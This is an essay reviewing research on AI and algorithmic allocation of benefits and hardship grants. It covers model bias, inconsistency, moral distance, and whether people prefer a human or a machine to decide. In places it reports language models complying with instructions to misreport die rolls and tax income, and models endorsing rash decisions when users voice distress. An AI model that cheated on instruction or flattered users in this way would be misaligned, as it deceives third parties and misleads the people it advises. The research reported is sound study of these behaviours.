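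The models could always have split the money equally, the equivalent of the random draw for the kidney, but they rarely did so when the causes of need differed. Differences between models can't fully explain the contrast with the kidney experiment, because GPT-5.4 mini took part in both. A better explanation is that a drinker who isn't in treatment may soon lose the next job too, which is a reason to spend the money elsewhere. That could justify giving more to people in recovery, but it doesn't as easily justify giving less to someone who quit a job than to someone who lost one.

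Lukk notes that the pattern resembles survey findings on whom the public thinks deserving, and is troubled that models reproduce it. The pattern also penalizes candour, because it gives an applicant who drinks a reason to blame weak sales instead. A formula based only on rent and income would treat all these applicants alike.

Race and gender, which Lukk signalled through names, mattered much less, and their effect depended on the test. When appeals differed only in the names, nearly every model split the money equally, with Grok 4.20 the main exception. When the appeals also told different stories, making the comparison less obvious, the average gap was $121 between White applicants and others and $102 between men and women. Some of that may be noise, because the measure ignores the direction of each model's gap, so chance alone would keep it above zero. The direction of bias also changed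 with the test. Models rated Asian applicants slightly above White ones when they saw one appeal at a time, but ranked them slightly below when they saw several together. An agency that tested its system only on appeals with different names and identical stories could therefore miss bias.

### One named child against millions

C's letter raises the separate question of whether a vivid story gets more than a statistic. Psychologists have struggled to confirm that people favour identifiable victims, but some language models clearly do. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models on versions of the classic experiments in March and April 2026. Each model could give up to $5 either to a named child with a short life story or to a large group described only in figures.

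| Model | Average gift to the named child | Average gift to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

Across all 16 models, the child got $4.06 and the group $3.79. This gap is modest, but the differences between companies' models were very large. When models had to divide a single $5 between the two, the child received $2.47 and the group $1.28, and the models kept the rest.

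Emotional prompts widened the gap between gifts to identified victims and gifts to a group. Models gave identified victims $3.35 after answering questions about their feelings towards words such as "baby" and "home", compared with $2.84 after arithmetic problems, while gifts to the group barely changed. Telling the models to think step by step, a common way to make them more careful, nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan suggests that each sentence of sympathetic reasoning leads to more, though this is still a guess. Only an instruction to compare lives saved per dollar removed the effect. Warning the models about the bias made it worse, because they gave the child as much as before and the group less.

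These experiments probably overstate how strong the effect would be in a benefits office. The child's name, Rokia, comes from the best-known study of the effect, and the models could nearly always describe the effect when Raiyan asked about it, so some may have been reproducing the published result. Giving away $5 is also very different from ranking claims under written criteria.

A related test presented the same facts with and without expressions of distress. In one scenario, a writer earning about $75 a month from essays describes burnout and says that writing is the only thing that lets them breathe. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports that five of six commercial models, all but Claude Opus, more readily endorsed a premature decision when the user expressed distress. The models were giving advice rather than dividing money, but a caseworker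 who asks one whether an exception is reasonable is also seeking its endorsement.

### Asking again, or asking differently

A model's answer can also change with how the question is asked, even when nothing about the applicant has changed. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 divide goods among people who valued them differently. Human participants often chose the split that left everyone about equally satisfied. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom produced that split, but consistently picked it as the fairest from a menu. Han and colleagues also found that the question affected which criterion models used to judge their own share of a treasure. Models tended to reason about fair portions or envy when asked whether the share was acceptable, but about their own gain when asked whether they would swap. Newer models were not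 reliably closer to people. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent, matched human answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4 14B.

The wording of a prompt is part of an agency's policy, even though a technician could change it in an afternoon without telling the public.

A model can also give a different result when it repeats the same task. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) had two models rank 1,584 homeless households and young people in St. Louis by comparing their real assessments in pairs, then repeated the process. Agreement between the two rankings from the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A household near the top of one list could easily be in the middle of the next. The models' rankings also had almost no relation to the city's official vulnerability scores.

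The mismatch with the official scores is weak evidence against the models, because the scores are poor too. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a study of Los Angeles, notes that one of the same questionnaires tended to score White clients higher and did not capture people's true vulnerability. The mismatch between a model's two rankings is stronger evidence, since they cannot both be right. But Pokharel and colleagues had to keep the records on their own computers, so they used only Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which were small for the time. Larger models they tested on public data usually gave the same answer when shown the same pair again.

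### Hardship that no form asks about

There is some evidence that language models respond to circumstances a formula would miss. In experiments, they excused patients who could not have known about a risk and gave more to applicants who had begun treatment. But the researchers stated the crucial fact plainly in a short text. They did not bury it in a long letter or test whether a model would ask about information the applicant had left out.

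The ability to respond to a letter also brings back the partiality that defenders of automation hoped to remove. An institution can measure how much of each it is getting. Suppose household C either mentions or leaves out the 600 a month it spends on medicine, and writes either plainly or movingly. The fund gives all four letters to a model many times, with these invented average grants:

| | Plain letter | Moving letter |
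|---|---|---|
| No mention of medicine | 20 | 90 |
| Mentions medicine | 170 | 240 |

Mentioning the medicine adds 150 to the grant, for a hardship the form would have missed. The letter's moving style adds another 70, which reduces what A and B receive. Before anyone applies, the fund can check how much a moving style sways the model by running the same letter through it a thousand times, which it couldn't do with a caseworker.

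The fund could also have the model only list the costs each letter mentions and leave the division to the formula. That would remove the 70 and keep the adjustment for medicine, if the model identifies medicine costs as reliably in dull letters as in moving ones.

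## Does delegating a decision weaken concern for the people it affects?

Once a language model reads household C's letter and lists the household's costs, nobody at the hardship fund has to read it. The staff might then feel less responsible for what happens to C. Moral distance is this weakening of felt responsibility when something stands between people and those their choices affect. Delegation could create it because a decider may never see the applicant, or may put some of the blame on the machine. Vague instructions also let people get a harsh result without having to ask for it, and people who stop judging cases may become worse at judging them.

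### Distance from the poor

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that automated welfare tools give the nation the "ethical distance" it needs to make inhuman choices about poor people. She compares the tools to nineteenth-century poorhouses, which hid poverty from the middle class.

One of the cases in Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* is Indiana, which hired IBM and other companies in 2006 to automate applications for food assistance, Medicaid and cash benefits. Caseworkers had each been responsible for particular families. Under the new system they worked through a queue of tasks, so nobody was in charge of a family's case from start to finish. Over three years the state refused more than a million applications, 54 per cent more than in the three years before.

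Eubanks documents the harm to applicants thoroughly, but it is harder to know what officials felt. Lost documents and overloaded call centres could have produced many of the refusals even if every worker cared. Her comparison with poorhouses is also awkward, because people ran them, and Americans had found ways to avoid looking at the poor long before they had computers.

Older evidence suggests that people are less willing to hurt someone they can see. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, 65 per cent of participants gave what they thought was the strongest electric shock to a man in another room. When the man sat in the same room, 40 per cent did.

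### Vague instructions and dishonesty

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. Each of 597 participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who reported ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it, and the researchers varied how they instructed the machine.

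| How people reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Chose which example data to train the machine on | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, a person had to write that a 1 should count as a 6, whereas with the dial they only had to move it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating feel less wrong because people don't have to see themselves as lying.

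The experiment's design may explain part of the drop. The dial had seven settings and only one was fully honest, so someone who picked at random would look honest 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls themselves. They also held in a second experiment, where 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

A minister who tells a contractor to reduce overpayments is similarly setting a goal without choosing the rules for meeting it. If the minister had to approve a rule for each kind of claimant, the unfair ones would be harder to overlook. But officials can still adopt an unfair rule when it is explicit, as they did with Robodebt's averaging rule.

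In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary words for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty, but no more often from machines than from people. The researchers then repeated this with a task modelled on tax, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and 35 per cent of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they wanted human agents to declare. So using a machine instead of a human agent mattered much less than whether people could be vague.

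When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

In tests by Köbis and colleagues, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness reduced cheating less than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best at the end of the user's instructions. An institution would therefore need a specific ban for each kind of abuse, and the person best placed to add it may also be the person it is meant to restrain.

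This is the strongest evidence that removing people from a process removes a safeguard, because some of them would have refused. It is unclear how many real officials would refuse. Participants risked only a small payment, while a caseworker who disobeys may lose their job, and most of the officials involved in Robodebt went along with it.

### Sharing the blame with a machine

People often behave more selfishly when they decide with someone else. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, 26 per cent of people who decided alone chose a selfish option, compared with 65 per cent when two people had to agree on it. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, asked whether a computer partner has the same effect.

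The experiment had 399 participants, mostly students. A decider could take 12 euros and leave 2 for a stranger, or choose a split that gave each of them 10. Some deciders chose alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions. When the decider had a partner, human or computer, the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it.

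People who decided with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided alone. Those who decided with a computer felt about as little responsibility as those with a human partner. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how guilty they expected to feel if the selfish split went ahead, or in how often they chose it.

The result is some evidence against the claim that machines make people callous, but it doesn't disprove it. With only about 60 deciders in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 25 percentage points or more, though it would probably have detected an effect as large as Dana's. Kirchkamp and Strobel also told people exactly how the computer behaved, whereas officials usually don't know how their software reaches a result.

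People sometimes avoid delegating to machines. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) had participants delegate a task that affected a third person's money, either to another participant or to an algorithm that copied how people had played before. Kirchkamp and Strobel, citing an earlier version of the work, report that 73.5 per cent chose the human. Impartial observers also rewarded people more for delegating to a human, whatever the outcome. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the pattern, so Gogoll and Uhl suspect that people dislike using machines for moral tasks as such.

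A much larger study, Hüholt and Szech's *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), found the opposite. It gave 5,639 people a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice. Among 800 people, mostly students, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI system and 6.75 per cent when it was another participant. In representative samples from Germany and the United States, the corresponding figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

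Gogoll and Uhl's participants chose between delegating to a person and delegating to a machine, with observers ready to judge them, whereas Hüholt and Szech offered each participant only one kind of delegate, and the alternative was to decide alone. People may prefer a human when they compare the two directly, yet hand over a burden more easily when the only help available is a machine than when it is a person. An official with a backlog and new software is closer to the second situation. Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants still kept the decision themselves.

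Hüholt and Szech think people talk themselves into delegating. More people delegated to the AI system when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.7 per cent against 25.9), and fewer delegated to a person (15.9 against 20.7). People who could delegate to the system also rated AI's moral ability higher when the donation was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so existing opinions about AI don't explain the difference in ratings, but it is small.

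People who delegated felt less responsible, by about three-quarters of a point on the same kind of scale, and the difference was larger for those who delegated to the AI system. This is only a correlation, and people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. More worryingly, only 16.8 per cent of people who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 41 per cent of those who found it very difficult. If officials do the same, they will delegate the cases that most need thought.

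Sharing a decision with software could also make a human reviewer less likely to correct its mistakes. Hüholt and Szech cite work by Krügel and colleagues in which people left a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefited them. A reviewer whose manager counts cleared files has a similar reason to let a wrong refusal stand.

### What the bank's staff said they lost

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 53 advisers and managers at the German bank that introduced CleverLoan, and 11 people at the software company. The interviews include rare first-hand accounts from people who gave up decisions they used to make. Advisers still met customers and entered their details, but did not know how the system reached its final answers.

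Experienced advisers felt the system had taken away the main part of their job. One said being an adviser had been something like being a town's mayor or pastor, someone anyone could go to for advice. Now several saw themselves as data entry assistants. Newer advisers, many of whom had come from the front desk, were pleased. They could do a job that once required years of training, and when the system refused a loan they didn't have to argue about it.

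Danielsen quotes an adviser from the same research team's interviews who expressed clear moral distance, saying, "I more or less don't care which loan goes through". But other staff believed the system excluded certain groups of customers, and they could not see why two apparently identical people got different interest rates. Having to deliver those decisions added to their moral burden.

All of these advisers met their customers, so not seeing them cannot explain why one adviser stopped caring. She said it was because neither she nor the bank took any risk with the system. For some people, concern seems to fade when they lose the power to act on it, while others remain concerned and become distressed.

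Advisers spent some of the time the software saved on selling. CleverLoan alerted them when a customer had applied for a loan elsewhere, and one adviser invited such a customer in and persuaded them to borrow from the bank instead. Combining several debts can leave a customer better off, but the system's prompts now guided the adviser's attention.

The interviews took place in 2019, two years after the fully automated version arrived, so they rely on memory. Experienced staff also had a reason to praise the work that had given them status. Strich and colleagues did not measure how kindly advisers had treated customers before the change.

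### Does judgement fade without practice?

The adviser's indifference might fade if the bank gave her back the power to decide. A loss of skill would be harder to undo. Writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum warn that relying on calculation could change people's morality, perhaps irreversibly, until "right" means only the correct output. The philosophers Shannon Vallor and John Danaher have also worried that people who leave moral choices to machines will lose moral skill and become passive.

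The argument that delegation weakens people's ability to judge cases well depends on three assumptions. The first is that judging a case well takes skills, such as noticing what is missing from a file and imagining how a family lives. The second is that people need practice to keep those skills. The third is that delegation removes that practice and nothing replaces it.

There is reasonable evidence that professional knowledge declines. A manager at the German bank said that staff would now make "nonsense" loan decisions if they had to decide alone. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) describes an accounting firm whose employees lost skills over several years of relying on automated software. As they depended on it more, they became complacent. They paid less attention to their work, stopped maintaining their competence and checked the results less carefully, which made them depend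 on it even more.

Whether empathy declines in the same way is much less certain, since none of these studies measured anyone's empathy before and after an office automated. Tania Singer's experiments suggest that training can strengthen compassion, but not that a few years without practising it at work would weaken it. People also use empathy with their families and friends, so it may decline less than accounting skills, which few accountants practise outside work.

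People who decide cases themselves can also lose concern for those affected. A caseworker who gets through sixty files a day learns to decide quickly, and may stop imagining the people in them. A reviewer who can't judge a case is of little use as a safeguard, so an agency could help staff keep up their judgement by having them decide a few files slowly before they see the system's answer. Comparing the two answers would also test the software.

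### Weaker anger at machines

Concern for the people a decision harms also comes from outside the institution. Angry voters, journalists and relatives can force an agency to pay people back. But Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* that people assign less blame, feel less outrage and want less punishment when a machine does harm than when a human does the same thing.

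In studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues, people were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist's prescription errors than with a human's. People also felt less outrage at sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible, partly because they thought it had no prejudiced motive. They were also less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory system. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to people's belief that AI has fewer intentions and feelings than humans do.

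They may be right about the software, but a worker who loses her job to it is harmed just as much, and the company that bought it can still be at fault. The danger is that people forgive the company as well. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022) found that people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to a person. An employer planning unpopular dismissals could use software to avoid blame in the same way. Staff at the German bank said that customers accepted a "no" more readily from the machine, but Danielsen suspects that the customers felt powerless, not satisfied.

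Weaker anger does not always mean less pressure on an agency, because automated errors can affect so many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials wrong 1,000 people and 4 per cent complain. The agency gets 40 complaints, probably about different things. If a program wrongs 10,000 people and only 2 per cent complain, the agency gets 200 complaints about the same fault. Scale may help explain why the Dutch scandal could bring down a cabinet. Weak reactions are most likely to hide smaller failures, since a program that wrongs 1,000 people would lead to only 20 complaints at the same rate.

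Hu and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly when the researchers made the AI seem more human and raised people's expectations of it. Raising expectations seems a reasonable remedy, but giving a benefits system a name and a face is not, because it would encourage people to blame something that cannot refund them.

### What distance protects

Some distance from customers is useful, and the bank wanted it because its managers blamed high default rates on advisers' inconsistent and subjective judgements. Strich and colleagues illustrate the earlier approach with Tim, an imaginary customer who wants a loan to renovate his house. He sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank, but his adviser, Sarah, has known him for years and approves a loan she might have refused a stranger with the same records.

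Some advisers tried to bring that favouritism back. They worked out which answers led to refusals and altered them for customers who seemed nice. One knew that the system rejected people who had recently moved to Germany, and changed a customer's recorded stay from one year to two. Such changes could spare people from a harsh rule, but only if an adviser liked them, which was less likely for newcomers who were shy or spoke little German.

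Distance also protects deciders from pressure. Before CleverLoan, Tim could have pleaded with his adviser, Sarah, or offered to pay more interest, and a customer with good connections could have done so more effectively. Neither would gain anything from an adviser who cannot change the decision. Sarah Murnaghan's parents won an exception for their daughter partly because they could appeal to officials and judges, while families without a campaign kept waiting.

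There is also a case for sparing the people who decide. An official who shares the distress of every refused applicant may burn out or learn to ignore it. Compassion is less tiring, as Singer found, but refusing someone in need because the money has run out still hurts. Delegating the decision relieves staff of that pain, though this can also make refusing too easy, and the evidence doesn't establish how much distance is enough.

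These benefits come from separating an official from a particular applicant, so the people who set the rules could see the results without losing them. The hardship fund could let its formula decide the grants and still send the people who chose *e* to visit ten randomly chosen households each month. The visitors could not change those households' grants, so pleading with them would be pointless, but they could change the formula for everyone. The visits would have to include households that got nothing, because those are the easiest to forget.

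## What do the people affected want?

The officials who chose the hardship fund's *e* could learn from their monthly visits how the grants worked out, and could ask the households whether they would rather have a person decide. Researchers have asked thousands of people similar questions, and the answers conflict. Most people object to machines making life-and-death decisions, yet most participants in one experiment chose an algorithm to divide their own earnings.

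### Decisions about life and death

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited online. In most of them, each participant read a short case in which either a person or a machine made a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make such decisions.

| Decision | Human decider | Machine |
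|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants rated the machine's decision less acceptable even when it made the same choice as the doctor and the child recovered, so fear of bad results cannot fully explain the aversion. Bigman and Gray think part of the reason is that machines seem to lack a mind. Participants rated how well each decision-maker could think and how much it could feel. They gave the parole computer 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and the human committee 3.88 and 3.70. In several of the studies, the differences in these two ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in acceptability.

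That analysis relies on correlations between ratings, but a further experiment supports it. Bigman and Gray varied how they described a human colonel who ordered a drone strike. Participants thought it more acceptable for him to decide when he was described as having a high capacity for feeling (3.24 against 2.76) or for thinking (3.27 against 2.71).

If lack of feeling makes machines unacceptable, people should be more willing to accept a machine that seems to feel. Bigman and Gray tested this with recordings of a medical computer that either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it did. Participants rated the expressive version higher for feeling (1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.14 for the flat one), but acceptability hardly changed (2.29 and 2.43). Bigman and Gray suggest that people find a machine with apparent feelings unsettling, which may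 have cancelled the benefit. The test was also fairly weak, because a rating of 1.95 means that few participants believed the computer had feelings.

Keeping a person in charge helped more. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 picked a doctor advised by the computer, 32 a doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. A higher success rate also helped when people compared the doctor and the computer directly. The share who chose the computer was 7 per cent when both had a 75 per cent success rate, and 72 per cent when the computer's rate was 95 per cent. A higher success rate did not raise approval among people who read about only one decider.

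None of these cases was about money, and the participants were observers with nothing to gain or lose. Bigman and Gray also did not test whether people would object as much to machines making decisions with no moral component.

### Dividing their own earnings

*Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) studied whether people would choose a person or an algorithm to redistribute money they had earned. Its 192 participants, nearly all students, won tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired the participants, and each chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random.

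The human decider was a stranger who was paid a fixed fee and told only to "make a fair decision". The algorithm copied the answers of 506 people in a survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76 per cent of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone and 22 per cent would have split them equally, so the algorithm did each with those probabilities.

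Participants chose the algorithm about 63 per cent of the time. Fear of favouritism does not seem to be the reason. The share stayed almost the same in sessions where everyone could see which of two paintings the others preferred, a trivial difference that can make people favour their own side.

Once participants saw the results, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than automated ones on a seven-point scale, for both fairness and satisfaction. This analysis, in *Ruled by robots*, controls for the number of tokens each person ended up with. When the analysis also included people who had no choice of decider, the gap in fairness ratings halved and was no longer statistically significant.

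Participants cared much more about whether the decision followed a principle. A decider might equalise all earnings, equalise only what came from luck, equalise what came from luck and talent but not effort, or leave all earnings alone. Participants rated decisions that fitted none of these principles 1.38 points lower for fairness. They tolerated principles they didn't share, as long as the decider applied them consistently.

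The algorithm broke this rule in 13 per cent of its decisions, compared with 3 per cent for people, because it drew its treatment of each kind of token separately. It could split what one player had earned by effort while letting the other keep a lucky win. A better design would remove that fault. The hardship fund's formula, which applies one *e* to everyone, would likewise be more consistent than a language model that changes its answer when someone asks twice.

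### Faster decisions or fewer mistakes

The students risked a few euros, whereas a wrong decision about benefits can leave a family short of food. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, some of them on benefits, how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept for a faster decision.

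In the first study, 987 Americans compared a public servant who took eight weeks with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly refused more people. On average, they would accept 2.4 more wrongful refusals per 100 applicants to save a week. In a similar study of Universal Credit with a four-week wait, 1,462 British participants would accept 5 more. In both countries, benefit claimants were less willing than other people to let the program decide, by about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

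A third study had 800 Americans choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave nearly as much weight to errors as non-claimants did, but only about half as much to speed, which is surprising because claimants are the ones who wait.

Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI program by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. In Britain, where the researchers paid people for accurate guesses, non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high, but claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, did not guess detectably better.

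The difference between the groups was less clear in the third study, where claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. But non-claimants guessed wrong in all three studies, and a government that relied on their guesses about willingness would automate more than claimants want. Non-claimants were trying to use cognitive empathy, some of them for money, but their guesses were less reliable than asking claimants directly.

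When the British program was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, people slightly preferred the public servants, with an average of 45.4 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Every program in the studies made at least as many mistakes as officials, so the studies do not show what claimants would think of software that made fewer.

### Being heard and being counted

People care about how an institution reaches a decision, as well as how accurate and fast it is. Research on procedural justice, the fairness of the process, offers two explanations. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want some control over the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that a fair process also shows people that they have standing and deserve respect. Some experiments favour the second explanation. Robert Folger found in 1977 that being able to speak reduced people's sense of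 injustice even when it did not improve the result. Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that people saw a decision as fairer when they could speak, even if it was too late to change anything.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two explanations on automated hiring. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to face. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

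| Feature | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A person decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| A person decides among applicants whom AI lets through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A person reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a person from the start | 12.9 |
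| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent auditors check for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more mistakes. The value they placed on human involvement did not rise with the error rate either, and it fell slightly at the highest rate.

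This fits the idea that people value a process partly for the respect it conveys, but doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants might doubt that appeals work in a system with so many errors. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took applicants no time or effort.

Respect may also depend on whether a process considers the whole person. *Ruled by robots* (2022), an earlier version of Chugunova and Luhan's paper, reports that Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people regarded algorithms as reductionist in decisions about promotion and performance. Wang and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that eliminating group bias does not always seem fair if it means overlooking individual circumstances. The same complaint appears in the title of Binns and colleagues' study of how people perceive algorithmic justice, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a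 Percentage'* (2018).

*Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* (2026) found that older workers who felt algorithms were evaluating them tended to be less satisfied with their jobs. A feeling that the organisation was dehumanising them accounted for most of the link, and workload for much less. But this is a correlation, and unhappy workers may be quicker to notice that software is evaluating them.

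### Kind words from a machine

Institutions might try to answer the complaint about respect with warmer messages, which AI can write well. In one experiment, medical professionals compared answers to patients' questions without knowing whether a doctor or AI had written them. They preferred the AI's answers in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases and thought them more empathetic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, observers rated AI as more compassionate than even trained crisis responders.

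AI replies lose some of their advantage when people believe that AI wrote them. *Third-party evaluators* describes research in which AI replies generally made people feel more supported than human replies did, but people felt more heard when they thought a human had written the reply. When the researchers labelled every reply truthfully, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

Involving a person may not stop people from seeing AI advice as less empathic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice labelled as human more empathic than advice labelled as AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone.

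In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between empathy from a human and from an AI. In the first study, they imagined 20 painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from either a "HUMAN" or an "AI" deck and got a reply that really came from that source. Across four studies, people chose the human deck more often, but when they chose the AI deck, they rated the replies as better and felt more heard.

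People rated only the replies they had chosen, so those who like AI may have raised its ratings. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because AI also did well in earlier experiments that assigned the replies. Reactions also vary between individuals. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a 2026 study of a chatbot that helps people deal with stress, one user called its imitation of empathy annoying, while another found a message kind despite knowing it was automated.

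All of these studies are about comfort rather than decisions about who gets something. A kind, truthfully labelled letter might make a refusal easier to read, but Bigman and Gray's results for a computer with an expressive voice suggest that warmth would not make people much more willing to let software refuse them.

### Why the answers conflict

The kind of decision explains some of the disagreement. In their review of earlier research, Chugunova and Luhan note that people hand over analytical tasks to computers more readily than social ones. Dividing tokens is close to arithmetic once someone has chosen a principle, but deciding parole is not. Bigman and Gray's description of parole stressed the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which a computer seems particularly unfit to judge. Economic decisions include both kinds of task, since adding up a household's income is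 analytical and deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive is social.

Having a personal stake also affects what people want, but not always in the same direction. The students in Hamburg had money at risk and chose the algorithm, while benefit claimants had more at risk than other people and were warier of AI. The kind of loss each group faced may explain the difference, since no student risked a false accusation of fraud or an empty bank account.

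People also compare the machine with the human they expect to get instead. In some of Bigman and Gray's cases, that was a doctor or officer with "a great capacity for both rational thinking and for emotional compassion". In Hamburg, the human was a stranger who knew only how many tokens each player had won, while the algorithm drew on the views of hundreds of people. Machines can do well when the human might have favourites. According to Chugunova and Luhan, when a computer rather than a manager handed out lists of items to collect, workers in an Alibaba warehouse found the lists fairer and worked almost 20 per cent more efficiently. College students in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* thought AI marked their work more fairly than teachers did, partly because its marking seemed more transparent.

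How a question is asked can also change the answer. The computer's higher success rate swayed people who saw it beside the doctor's, but not people who were shown only the computer or only the doctor. Something similar may have happened with appeals. Dong and colleagues told one group of British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant, and this did not make them detectably more willing to accept AI. The American job seekers saw systems with and without appeals side by side, and appeals mattered to them. An agency that surveys its claimants should therefore show them the two real options, its current staff and the software, side by side with the error rates and waiting times of each.

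### Are people's preferences in their interests?

People may prefer a trade that would leave them worse off. The British participants would accept an extra 5 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal to get a decision a week sooner. Since 5 per cent of 20 weeks is one week, they were treating a wrongful refusal as no worse than 20 weeks of waiting. For the American participants, the equivalent was about 42 weeks. Someone who wins an appeal within a month would gain from either trade, but someone who gives up after the refusal could lose years of payments. Few participants probably did this calculation, and many would not know how long an appeal takes.

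People may also ask for a human without checking what the human can do. A person sees every application if AI only makes suggestions, but nobody sees the ones it rejects if it screens applicants first. Job seekers in Wang's study preferred AI that only makes suggestions by just 3 percentage points, and the gap did not grow when the system made more mistakes. An employer could satisfy most of their wish for a human by having someone review only the applicants who pass the screening, which would not protect anyone the software had wrongly rejected.

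Some preferences about who decides are preferences about the result. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an online survey experiment in which people's views of an algorithm's fairness depended heavily on whether it had decided in their favour. The outcome affected their views more than being told that the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups. Similarly, Chugunova and Luhan's participants were more likely to choose a human when they had earned more than their partner by effort or talent. In the hardship fund, household C would probably ask for a caseworker, who might be moved by its letter, and household A might prefer a formula with a high *e*, so counting their votes would not show which method was fairer.

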